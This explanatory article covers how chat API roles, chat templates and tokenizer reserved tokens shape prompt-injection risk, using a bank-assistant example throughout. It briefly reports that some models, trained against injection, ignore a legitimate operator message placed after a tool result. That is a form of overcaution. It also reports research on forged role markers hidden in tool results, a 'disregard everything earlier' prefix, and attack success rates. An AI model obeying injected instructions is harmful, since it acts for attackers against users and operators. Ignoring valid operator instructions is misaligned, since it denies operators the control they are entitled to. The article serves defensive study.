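# How a shared chat API format affects language model security and the spread of attacks

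## What is the shared chat format, and how does a message reach the model?

A chat API is the interface through which an application sends a conversation to a language model and gets back the next reply. OpenAI, Meta, Google, Alibaba and others build their models differently, but an application can send most of them a conversation in much the same format, as a list of messages. Each message has a label, called its role, that gives its origin. Instructions from the company running the application usually have the role "system", a customer's question has "user", the model's earlier replies have "assistant", and the output of a program that the model has called has "tool".

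Roles matter for security because developers want them to carry different authority. A bank, for example, wants its assistant to put the bank's rules above a customer's wishes and to ignore an order a stranger typed into the reference line of a payment. Developers can easily express these priorities in the message list, but whether the model follows them depends on four layers that handle the list after it leaves the application: the request schema, the chat template, the tokenizer and the trained model.

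### From a list of messages to a string

Suppose the bank's application sends two messages. The system message tells the assistant to help the bank's customers and never to disclose account numbers. The user message asks when the local branch opens on Saturday. The request schema, which is the structure of the data the application sends, gives each message two fields, one for the role and one for the content. A customer who types the word "system" into the chat window changes only the content, because the bank's software sets the role field to "user".

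A model cannot take this list of messages as input. A chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", the small units of text that a model works with, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly downloadable models. A short program called the chat template therefore joins the messages into one string. Between them it inserts role markers, which are fixed runs of characters that show where a message begins or ends and whose it is.

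Different models use different templates. Alibaba's Qwen models use ChatML, which came from OpenAI, and Meta's Llama 3 has its own format. The table shows, in order, what each template puts around the bank's two messages, according to Qwen's *Key Concepts* and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

| Part of the string | ChatML-style template (Qwen3) | Llama 3 template |
|---|---|---|
| Very beginning | nothing | a start-of-text marker |
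| Before the bank's rules | a turn-start marker, the word "system", a line break | a header-start marker, the word "system", a header-end marker, a blank line |
| The bank's rules | unchanged | unchanged |
| After them | a turn-end marker, a line break | an end-of-turn marker |
| Before the customer's question | a turn-start marker, the word "user", a line break | a header-start marker, the word "user", a header-end marker, a blank line |
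| The customer's question | unchanged | unchanged |
| After it | a turn-end marker, a line break | an end-of-turn marker |
| Cue for the reply | a turn-start marker, the word "assistant", a line break | a header-start marker, the word "assistant", a header-end marker, a blank line |
| Markers in total | 5 | 9 |

The two strings come from the same request and contain the bank's words unchanged, but they differ everywhere else. Both end by opening an assistant turn and leaving it empty. Hugging Face warns that without this cue, a model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it.

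Some templates also lose distinctions that the schema had kept. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, which covers Gemma 3 and earlier versions, lists only two roles, "user" and "model". A developer has to put system-level instructions inside the first user message, so the bank's rules and the customer's question would arrive in one turn under one label. The missing system role also affects research. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) compared three models under attack, giving Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 a safety-minded system prompt but running Gemma 2 without one because its template had no place for it. Google's later *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* lists a system role and an entirely new set of markers.

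Templates also differ in how they handle tool output. Qwen3's template places it inside a user turn, between a pair of tags, and Qwen describes tool results as "special user messages". Llama 4 gives tool output its own role, which Meta notes is named "ipython" in the string, not "tool". A template can also add text that nobody sent. According to the Qwen2.5 edition of Qwen's *Key Concepts*, if a request has no system message, the template adds a default one that introduces the assistant as Qwen. Qwen3 dropped this default.

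### From a string to numbers

The tokenizer splits the string into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Qwen's tokenizer, for instance, splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization", and English text averages three to four characters per token. Each number selects a vector, which is a list of values learned in training. The model's calculations start from these vectors, so the model never receives the characters.

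Almost all entries in the vocabulary are fragments of ordinary text. A few are reserved tokens, which the developer sets aside for markers. Qwen lists 151,643 ordinary entries and three reserved ones, for the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn. Later Qwen vocabularies have more reserved tokens, with 22 listed for the 2.5 generation, including some for tool use, images and code.

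Anyone can type the text that spells a reserved token. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when someone does. In Qwen3, the marker that opens a turn is twelve characters long. A tokenizer can encode those characters as the single reserved token or, treating them as plain text, as six ordinary tokens. Both encodings decode to the same characters, so the request, the text on the server and the audit log look the same either way. However, the model receives one special vector in the first case and six ordinary ones in the second.

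Whoever runs the server decides whether the marker's spelling becomes the reserved token. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, converts it even inside a tool result, while an option in Hugging Face's tokenizers splits it into ordinary tokens. An attacker who controls a web page or a payment reference can supply the marker's characters but can't control which token IDs they become. Because the same text can produce different tokens, even a complete transcript doesn't show exactly what the model received.

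### From numbers to behaviour

By this stage the bank's rules, the customer's question and the markers form one sequence. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write a prompt with a single user message as

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ joins pieces end to end, b and e are the markers that begin and end a turn, r₁ is the user's role label, m is the message and r₂ is the label of the assistant, whose turn comes next. The bank's request has one more stretch of the same pattern in front, for the system message. From the whole sequence the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until it produces a token that signals the end.

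That procedure handles m and r₁ in the same way, as tokens that influence the next one. In an SQL injection, by comparison, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and programmers can fully prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the field's content to the database separately so that the database can never run it as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, writing that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

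Roles affect a model's behavior because of how it was trained. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, has no prompt format, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*. Developers then train it further on conversations laid out in their own template, and it learns to answer what follows a user marker and comply with what follows a system marker. Many developers reinforce this by training the model on an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from some roles override those from others. The learned behavior depends on the exact format, and Hugging Face cautions that performance becomes "drastically worse" with the wrong markers. Products rely on this behavior, but it is still only a strong tendency learned from examples, whereas the request schema keeps role and content in separate fields no matter what the content is.

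### Attacks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker is usually the user, trying to get around the model developer's rules. Prompt injection instead aims to make the model obey someone who has no authority to instruct it, by placing instructions in text that the model processes. In direct prompt injection, that person is the user, such as a bank customer whose message persuades the assistant to ignore the bank's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives through a tool, a file or a web page, and the attacker may never use the application. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve the candidate.

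Terms vary somewhat. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls all attacks that a user types "direct prompting attacks", counts jailbreaks as one kind, and uses "injection" only for indirect attacks. The most important distinction in practice is between text the user wrote and text from a third party, because the user is also a victim when the attack comes from a third party.

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which it achieves its stated goal. Jiang and colleagues define it for jailbreaks as the number of harmful responses divided by the number of inputs. They judged harmfulness in two ways. One method searched each response for stock phrases of refusal and counted any response without them as harmful; the other used a second model trained as a moderator. For an attack that stripped the markers from prompts to Vicuna, an early open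 model, the first method gave a success rate of 90.6% and the second 40.4%. The first method counts even a rambling, useless answer as harmful if it contains no refusal phrase. Success rates are therefore comparable only if researchers scored them the same way.

An attack transfers when it was built for one model and succeeds against a different one. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* tests forged role markers on four model families. The forged text follows the same pattern in each family but uses that family's own markers. High success on all four would show that the method works widely, but not that the attack transfers, because it had to be rewritten for each template.

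### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on indirect injection concerns agents, which are models with tools to read mail, search files or move money. This research often uses two test suites, which measure different things.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent follows an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool's result. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. In one, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review is an instruction to book an appointment. Each case assumes that the agent has already called the right tool and received the result containing the attacker's instruction. For the 30 instructions that do direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, the attack succeeds if the agent next calls the tool needed to carry out the instruction. The other 32 instructions steal data, and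 these attacks succeed only if the agent fetches the private data and then sends it to the attacker. The main count excludes outputs too garbled to classify.

When a written prompt explained to GPT-4 how to use tools, 24% of the attacks succeeded. That rose to 47% when the researchers put a fixed line before each attack's instruction urging the model to disregard everything earlier. Against a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to call tools, the rates were 6.6% and 7.1%. The models are old now, but the gap between the two versions is a reason to attribute such rates to a model and its tool interface together.

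Later users of the suite sometimes change its scoring. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* counts a success as soon as the attacker's tool appears in the model's next output, so a data theft counts even if the model never takes the second step. This makes little difference for a capable model. In the original data-stealing tests, the prompted GPT-4 took the first step in 32.7% of cases and completed both in 31.9%. It matters more for the small Qwen-1.8B, which took the first step in 35.1% of cases and completed both in only 17.6%.

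*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces, for office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. The agent has to plan and carry out a whole task, sometimes with as many as 18 tool calls. In the banking suite, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker's goal is to send as much money as possible to another account. Ordinary code then checks the simulated bank to see whether the money moved. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a user task with an attacker's goal. By mid-2026 there were more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

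AgentDojo also records how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, which helps identify defenses that work by making the agent useless. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after they had accepted it. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect either resistance or incompetence, and the agent's score without an attack helps to tell which.

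### One schema, many formats

Models that accept the same requests can format them differently. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model, but Hugging Face uses them to show how far templates can diverge. Mistral's template puts instruction markers around the user's messages and leaves the replies unlabeled, while Zephyr's labels every speaker. In an earlier guide, *Templates for Chat Models*, Hugging Face complained that there was no standard for markers and that developers had trained models with "wildly different formatting". The remedy was chat templates, which hide these differences from programmers so that they can send the same list of messages to every model.

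Services that share a request schema can therefore still differ in template, tokenizer and training method, and attacks depend on these layers to different degrees. An attack that misuses a request field can be tried unchanged on any service that accepts the field. Forged role markers depend on the template, and their full effect may depend on whether the server's tokenizer turns them into reserved tokens. An injection in plain words can work without markers if training has left the model prone to follow instructions wherever they appear.

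## How did the format spread, and how much of it is really shared?

The list of labelled messages began in 2023 as the interface to OpenAI's models. Other companies and open-source projects copied it, which let developers switch models easily without rewriting their software. By 2026 two documents treated OpenAI's newer version of the interface as a common standard. Most of what spread was the request schema. Each provider still decides how much authority a system message has and which of two conflicting system messages prevails. Software that converts requests between providers' formats can also change the model's answer without raising an error.

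### ChatML and its promise

Early GPT models took unstructured text. A bank using one, for example, had to put its own rules and the customer's question into a single string, and only the wording distinguished them. In March 2023, OpenAI released a chat API and a short description of its underlying format, Chat Markup Language (ChatML).

OpenAI's first description of ChatML showed two ways to write such a conversation. In the list version, each marker is a separate object and the text between markers is an ordinary string. If a customer types a marker's characters, they stay inside a string, so software can tell them from a real marker. The string version puts markers and text in one run of characters. OpenAI called it the "unsafe raw string" format because user input that contains a marker can inject a message, and compared this to SQL injection.

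OpenAI also wrote that ChatML, by showing the model where each piece of text came from, gave an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". For that to work, the model must also give the marked roles different weight, which it hardly did in March 2023. OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained its models on only a few system messages and that they responded much more to examples from the user. It suggested that if instructions in the system message didn't work, developers could try putting them in a user message. The document's examples also had only three roles, system, user and assistant, so a web page or an incoming email would have had to arrive under one of those labels.

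The hope has not come true. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) still described prompt injection as a frontier security challenge. By then, OpenAI's products could browse the web and act in a user's other apps.

OpenAI had also told developers to expect the option of writing ChatML themselves, but few got it. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* describes how customers of its Azure cloud could send ChatML directly to one early version of GPT-3.5, which Microsoft retired for standard deployment in February 2025. GPT-4 was available only through the message list. A copy of OpenAI's description of ChatML, saved by edwardzjl (2023) in *openai's chat markup language*, shows that by December 2023 it carried a notice that the company wasn't currently maintaining it.

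The message list thus became the public interface for OpenAI's hosted models, and the string became an internal detail that OpenAI kept changing. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. An example in it has extra markers, one for the recipient of a message and one for the start of its content. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use a format called harmony. An application that sends a message list doesn't need to know about any of these changes.

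### How others copied it

Developers of open models, including Qwen's, borrowed the ChatML string format. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models have their own templates, so PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* overstates ChatML's reach when it describes it as the default template of Hugging Face models. Hugging Face's chat templates hide these differences, so open-source servers could accept the same message list for all of these models.

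The schema spread further than the string because it is easy to adopt. OpenAI's client library sends requests to a web address that the developer can change. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* tells developers to point the library at Anthropic's server, replace the API key and enter the name of a Claude model. The bank could try Claude by making only those changes to its code.

A server may accept a request but ignore parts of it. Anthropic lists 26 general request fields for this compatibility layer and ignores 14 of them. Most unsupported fields cause no error, and some matter for security. In OpenAI's format, a developer can mark a tool as "strict", which requires the model's calls to follow a declared structure. Anthropic's layer ignores this setting, so a bank that relied on it to keep malformed payment orders out of its systems would lose that protection without noticing. Anthropic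 directs developers who need the guarantee to its native API.

Others have copied that native API too. In October 2025, bbartels (2025) proposed adding an endpoint for Anthropic's format to the model server vLLM. Developers have since used such an endpoint to run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on models that Anthropic didn't make. Gateways, which accept requests in one format and forward them to several providers, translate between formats in both directions. An application may therefore use OpenAI's original chat API, OpenAI's newer Responses API or Anthropic's Messages API to reach a model from a company that designed none of them.

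### Open Responses

The Responses API suits agents better than the original chat API. An application can send it a list of items, which may be messages, tool calls, tool outputs or records of the model's reasoning. Open Responses, launched in January 2026, is an attempt to turn this interface into a specification for all providers. The goal, according to its *Specification*, is for developers to describe their inputs and outputs once and then run them on OpenAI, Anthropic, Gemini or local models.

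The accompanying schema, a file that lists every permitted field, still has many traces of its origin. An earlier copy of Open Responses' schema was titled *OpenAI API*. The version of 24 April 2026 (Open Responses, 2026) has a new title but gives OpenAI's server address. That version also added a field that labels an assistant message as commentary or final answer, with a warning that omitting the field can degrade performance on models like OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex. One description of the role field names eight roles, including "critic" and "discriminator", but the schema accepts only user, assistant, system and developer.

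Open Responses precisely defines the mechanics of a conversation, including the types of item, the states each item passes through and the events a server uses to stream a reply. A caller can require a tool call, forbid tool calls or name the tool to use, and servers must block calls to tools outside a permitted list. It also sets rules for history that the server stores and for encrypted reasoning that the caller sends back.

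Open Responses uses the same message roles as the original, OpenAI's Responses API, but its specification does not rank any role above another. The schema describes system messages as "System-level instructions that set global behavior" and developer messages as guidance that shapes the assistant's behavior, with no rule for a conflict between them or with the user. OpenAI explains in its Responses API reference that a message's role indicates an "instruction following hierarchy" and that the developer and system roles take precedence over the user role.

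The "instructions" field has lost some of its meaning in the same way. OpenAI says the field's text enters the model's context as a system or developer message. Open Responses describes the field only as additional instructions to guide the model, so a provider could give the text any role.

Open Responses comes closest to a ranking in its guidance on conversations that are too long for the model. A server may drop earlier parts, and Open Responses recommends choosing sensibly what to keep, such as system messages. Because this is only a recommendation, a server could discard the bank's rules and still comply, unless the caller has switched truncation off.

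The specification and the schema's message definitions also contain no rule for escaping role markers, which would ensure that a marker typed into a message stays ordinary text. The server converts the items into "whatever internal representation it uses", so the chat template and the tokenizer are left to the provider. Three years after ChatML, neither the specification nor these definitions include a warning like OpenAI's about unsafe raw strings.

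A standard could close the gap in escaping more easily than the gap in how models treat the system role. A model's tendency to follow the system role is only learned, so a provider can't guarantee it as it can a field name. Escaping happens in ordinary software, where a server can check whether message text has become a reserved token, much as it can check whether a tool is on the permitted list. Open Responses could therefore require escaping.

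An API currently complies if it implements the specification or adds to it. Two compliant servers could accept the same request from the bank, but one could put the bank's rules above the customer's wishes while the other could give the two equal weight.

### The IETF draft

A second document, *Multi-Provider Extensions for Agentic AI Inference APIs*, comes from outside the AI companies. Chen, Jalil and Cocker (2026), who work at Red Hat and Verizon, submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft calls the Responses API a de facto standard and compares its place to that of HTTP. It proposes a router between applications and providers that picks a provider for each request and switches to another when one fails.

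The draft has plenty about roles, but they are access-control roles, such as "admin" or "free_user", which determine which model a customer gets. Its security section covers credentials, privacy, audit logs, trust in providers, forged identity headers, access policies and rate limits. It doesn't cover prompt injection or the authority of a system message after the router has moved a conversation from one provider to another.

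Even the format of a request is unsettled. The draft's examples send requests to the Responses API's address but use the fields of OpenAI's older chat API, with "messages" in the request and "choices" in the reply. Open Responses instead uses "input" and "output", although one example in its specification also has "messages".

The draft has little formal weight. Chen and colleagues posted the first version as individuals in October 2025, and no IETF group had adopted it. Such drafts expire after six months unless renewed. The March 2026 revision was set to expire on 15 September 2026, and there seems to be no later version.

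### What a system message means to each provider

OpenAI intends the developer role for companies that build applications on its models, and it ranks their instructions above the user's. In the 2024 Model Spec, OpenAI also described a "platform" role for messages that it adds itself. According to the API reference, callers can't use this role and can choose only user, system or developer for the messages they send.

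Anthropic uses different terms for a similar idea. In its *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a system message comes from the "operator", the company running the application, and a user message comes from the end user. If the two messages conflict, the operator's takes precedence. OpenAI would call the bank a developer and Anthropic would call it an operator, but under both schemes the bank's rules should override the customer's wishes.

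The two companies long differed on where those rules could go. OpenAI's chat API accepts system messages anywhere in the list. Anthropic's API had a single field for the rules outside the list, and its documentation still stated in September 2025 that input messages had no system role.

In 2026, Anthropic began accepting system messages later in the message list on its recent models, mainly because of cost. A provider can cache the start of a conversation, storing the results of processing that text and reusing them for the next request, but only if the start is identical, byte for byte. The system field sits near the beginning, so a bank that adds one sentence to it halfway through a long conversation has to pay for the model to process everything again. A system message placed later in the list leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the provider can still reuse the cached results.

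According to Anthropic, a mid-conversation system message has the same authority as the top-level field, but the later instruction takes precedence when instructions conflict. The API also rejects requests that put such a message in the wrong place. The message can't come first in the list, and if it carries text, it normally has to follow a user turn and come either last or just before the assistant's reply.

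Even so, an operator's authority has limits. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that appear to work against the user, including those in system messages. The company advises that developers get better results by stating what has changed than by ordering the model to ignore the user.

The same role can have different effects even among one company's models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may treat a system message that comes directly after a tool result as untrusted text and ignore it. Anthropic attributes this to the models' training against prompt injection through tool results. A defense against prompt injection can therefore make a model ignore a real operator's valid request, even when it is sent in the correct role.

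API formats differ on where tool output goes. Anthropic's API puts it in a block inside a user message. LiteLLM's *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping* explains that the gateway moves this block into a separate item when it converts a request for the Responses API. Text that an attacker may have written is therefore part of a message labelled as the user's in Anthropic's format, but has no role label in Open Responses.

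Google's Gemini, like Anthropic's original API, takes system text in a separate field, according to design notes by caliban-ai, a small open-source project that supports Gemini and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

### What conversion loses

Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible layer removes every system and developer message from the conversation, joins them with line breaks and puts the result in the top-level field, ahead of everything else. An instruction that the bank sent after the customer's tenth question therefore ends up before the first. Anthropic documents this and recommends the native API to anyone who needs to add instructions partway through. But the request still succeeds, so a developer who hasn't read the documentation may never find out.

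The layer also ignores the names that OpenAI's format allows on messages. In 2023 OpenAI recommended using these names for worked examples. To teach a model to translate, a developer could send an English sentence as a system message named "example_user" and its French translation as another named "example_assistant". The layer would turn the two into consecutive lines of the system prompt, with no label to show that the second was an example reply to the first.

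Software that imitates a provider's API can break when clients start using a change to the original. In May 2026, Claude Code began putting system messages inside the message list, which Anthropic's API allowed by then. vLLM's imitation of that API allowed only user and assistant messages there. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Claude Code >= 2.1.154 breaks with vLLM Anthropic-compatible endpoint on DGX Spark*, reports that every prompt failed after an automatic update.

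Two developers proposed the same fix, which moves the system messages into the top-level field. Syraxius proposed it for vLLM in *Normalize Claude Code system messages*, and yalindogusahin (2026) proposed it for a gateway called agentgateway in *fix(llm/messages): normalize Claude Code in-conversation system messages*. yalindogusahin acknowledged that this "loses positional information". The agentgateway change would move the messages in every request, including those sent to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose APIs can accept a system message in the middle of a conversation.

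Before merging the system messages, Syraxius had tried leaving them where they were and, separately, relabelling them as user messages. Both approaches "completely messed up" the behavior of the Qwen models used for testing, whereas merging worked. This is one developer's experience, without measurements, but it suggests that changing the schema isn't enough to support mid-conversation system messages, because a model can handle them badly even when the server accepts them in the right place and passes them on unchanged.

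A collaborator on agentgateway doubted that the gateway should change. He argued that Anthropic can do what it likes with its own API, and that vLLM's version didn't quite match it, so vLLM should fix the difference. yalindogusahin then recorded Claude Code's traffic and found that Anthropic's server accepted the messages under a beta setting from April 2026. The developers had no shared rule to consult, so they had to work out what was correct by watching Anthropic's server. Both proposals were still open in June.

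Small differences in conversion can also affect a model's answers. In *Qwen 3 VL System Prompt*, a post on vLLM's forum, a user reports that a Qwen model gave worse answers when they sent it several system prompts through vLLM. When the user joined the prompts by hand with one line break, the output exactly matched that of Qwen's official service. The user suspected that vLLM was inserting two line breaks. Nobody in the thread proved it, but it would fit with how strongly models depend on the format they saw in training.

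LiteLLM warns in its documentation that a translation "only keeps what the target API can express". A gateway can at least make the loss visible. For example, caliban-ai rejects any system message that comes after the start of a conversation and returns an error, so developers know they can't use that feature.

The conversion may also begin partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* notes that a router or an automatic fallback can switch models without any action by the application, and that the new model may not accept system messages. The bank's instructions could then have one position and rank for the first ten turns and another for the eleventh.

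### One conversation, three orders of authority

Suppose the bank starts the conversation with the system instruction "Carry out any transfer the customer confirms." Someone using the customer's account asks to send £400. Before the assistant replies, the bank's fraud software adds a second system message saying that the customer's phone is stolen and forbidding all transfers. The assistant declines. The person then writes that it was a misunderstanding, the phone is back, and they confirm the £400 transfer.

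The bank sends this conversation to three services. The table shows the order of authority that follows from each provider's documentation.

| Service | Position of the fraud order | Order of authority, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, native API | after the request for £400, as a system message | fraud order; opening instruction; the person typing |
| Claude, OpenAI-compatible layer | directly after the opening instruction, before the conversation | opening instruction and fraud order together; the person typing |
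| Gemma 3 | inside a user turn, if the server accepts it | no ranking by role |

Under Claude's rule for the native API, the fraud order overrides the opening instruction because it is the latest system message, and the user can't cancel it.

The compatible layer keeps both of the bank's instructions above the user but merges them into one text, which permits any confirmed transfer in one line and forbids all transfers in the next. Claude would probably still refuse, because the ban is more specific and comes second. But the rule that a later system message prevails no longer applies, because there is now only one system message. The merge also hides from Claude that the theft report arrived after the first request.

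Gemma 3's template has no system role, so the fraud order has the same label as messages from the person it is meant to stop. That person's last message is more recent and withdraws the ban, and the model has to judge from the wording alone who is speaking. A gateway that relabelled system messages as user messages, as Syraxius tried, would create a similar weakness in models that do have a system role. The opening instruction would keep its rank, but the fraud order would drop to the user's level.

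Merging could also give a customer's words too much authority. When a user types something while the model is using tools, Anthropic suggests that the application can, on most models, relay it in a system message that introduces it as a message from the user. The company limits this to the conversation's own user and warns against putting web pages or tool output in system messages, since Claude would treat them as the operator's instructions. If a gateway merged such messages, the customer's sentence would move to the top of the conversation, beside the bank's own rules, and only the introductory phrase would mark it as the customer's.

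These security failures are possible but undocumented. The forum posts and proposed fixes describe rejected requests and poor answers. None describes an attacker exploiting a message's lost position or changed role, or measures how often a model would follow the wrong instruction after the conversion. The documentation does show that the conversion happens, including in Anthropic's own compatible layer, and that it removes information the native API's rule of authority depends on.

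## Why does text that imitates a role gain its authority?

Suppose the bank's assistant opens a supplier's invoice for a customer, and part of the invoice imitates a new message from that customer asking for a transfer. The request schema labels the invoice as tool output, and the chat template puts it in a tool turn. If the assistant makes the transfer anyway, something in the invoice has influenced it more than the label did.

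Researchers published two explanations in 2026. The first is that the authority comes from a reserved token. The attacker copies the marker that opens a turn, the server's tokenizer converts it into the reserved token, and the model responds as it would to a real new turn. The second is that the authority comes from style. The model infers who is speaking from how the text is written, so it can treat an invoice that sounds like the customer as the customer's own words, even if the invoice contains no markers. This difference matters in practice because whoever runs the server controls the tokens but not the style.

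### The same text with different tokens

A forged role marker usually includes both the marker's characters and its reserved token. Zhan and colleagues separated the two using pairs of prompts that decode to identical text. In both prompts, a tool result contains a forged block that closes the tool turn, opens a system turn with the attacker's instruction and then reopens a user turn. One prompt encodes the forged markers as reserved tokens and the other as ordinary tokens. The researchers ran 400 cases for each of InjecAgent's two attack types, direct harm and data theft.

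Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens also lengthens the prompt, by 7 to 33 tokens depending on the model, and this might change the model's behavior on its own. A third prompt therefore keeps the reserved tokens but breaks some ordinary words in the tool result into smaller pieces until the lengths match. The researchers then calculate

gap = success with reserved tokens at matched length − success with ordinary tokens

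The two prompts in this subtraction have the same characters and the same number of tokens. The control probably understates the gap, because it splits words in ways the tokenizer never does, and any confusion this causes lowers the first number.

The table gives the success rates in percent and the gap in percentage points. In the "plain words" version, labels such as "System:" replace the markers.

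| Model | Attack | Plain words | Ordinary tokens | Reserved tokens | Reserved, matched length | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 84.8 | 83.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data theft | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data theft | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 60.0 |
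| GLM-4.5 | data theft | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.3 | 92.7 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data theft | 57.8 | 39.3 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 39.3 |

For direct harm on Llama 3.1, the attack succeeds in 98.2% of cases with reserved tokens and in 97.8% when the prompt is also lengthened, so the extra tokens barely reduce its success. With ordinary tokens, success falls to 39.7% (a drop of 58.2 points from 97.8%, calculated before rounding). Plain words succeed in 51.6% of cases, so on this model a forged marker works less well than no marker unless the server converts it to a reserved token.

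The researchers repeated each test three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. Seven of the eight gaps passed, all except data theft on Qwen3-8B. To check whether disruption right next to the marker explained the result, they also moved the extra tokens there, and the gap on Llama 3.1 stayed above 40 points.

The gap in attack success between reserved and ordinary tokens is smaller on AgentDojo's longer tasks. It was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B. On the banking tasks, the attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 22.5% of the time with reserved tokens and 6.7% with ordinary ones. Forged markers succeed less often on AgentDojo with either kind of token, which leaves less room for a gap.

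### What the reserved token contributes

Zhan and colleagues tested whether the attack needs the exact reserved token by replacing only the learned vector at each forged marker and leaving every token in place. On Llama 3.1, the attack succeeded 96.1% of the time with the vector of a different reserved token, one used for tool calls. It succeeded 98.4% of the time with the vector of the most similar ordinary token, which was as good as the real one. With the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker, success fell to 58.4%. The attack on Llama 3.1 therefore needs a single vector of a suitable kind in that position, but it doesn't have to come from the exact reserved token.

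The differences were much smaller on Qwen3-8B, where success was 84.1% with the real vector, 86.9% with another reserved token's vector, 78.2% with the nearest ordinary token's vector and 76.9% with the average vector.

The preference for reserved tokens seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Base models don't stop at the end of a turn, so the researchers couldn't count their tool calls. Instead, they compared the scores a model gives to two possible next words, the names of the attacker's tool and the user's tool. The table shows how much the reserved tokens raised the score of the attacker's tool relative to the user's, in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities.

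| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

In all three pairs, the chat version favours the reserved tokens more than the base version does. The researchers attribute this to chat training, in which these tokens appear only where a turn really begins or ends, so the model learns to treat their vectors as a sign that a new turn has started. The comparison is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

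The token's authority may have little to do with the rank of the role it introduces. When the researchers changed the forged role from system to user, the gap moved by no more than 3 points on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-8B, although it shrank by 25 points on GLM-4.5. Llama 3.1 also gives little weight to its real system role. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on conflicting system and user instructions, such as to answer in different formats. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system in only 10% of these conflicts, less often than it followed the first of two conflicting instructions in a single user message.

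A forged system marker probably works by making the model respond as if the tool result has ended and a new instruction has begun, since imitating a real system turn can't give it authority that the real turn lacks. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) provides some evidence that such boundaries matter. The study tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, keeping the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changing how the instructions reached the model. When two instructions shared one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions arrived in separate messages, that share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points. The study used real boundaries, not forged ones, and didn't include Llama, but it shows that a boundary can change which instruction a model follows even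 when the wording stays the same.

### Why Qwen3-8B is different

On Qwen3-8B, most of the marker's effect comes from its spelling. In the direct-harm test, forged markers in ordinary tokens succeed 75.3% of the time and plain words 20.4%, so the marker's text adds about 55 points, compared with 8 for the reserved tokens. Capitalising the first letter of each marker, which leaves the number of tokens unchanged, lowered success by 39 points on Qwen3-8B but changed it by less than 10 points on the other models, including Qwen3-32B.

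Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues switched this off, the success rate of attacks using ordinary tokens fell from 74.7% to 35.7%, while the rate for reserved tokens rose slightly, from 84.3% to 86.8%. They conclude that reserved tokens affect the model directly, whereas without them the model has to infer from the text that a new turn has begun, often by reasoning about it. However, the share of replies with no tool call rose from 25% to 64%, so many of the failed attacks ended with the model taking no action rather than returning to the user's task.

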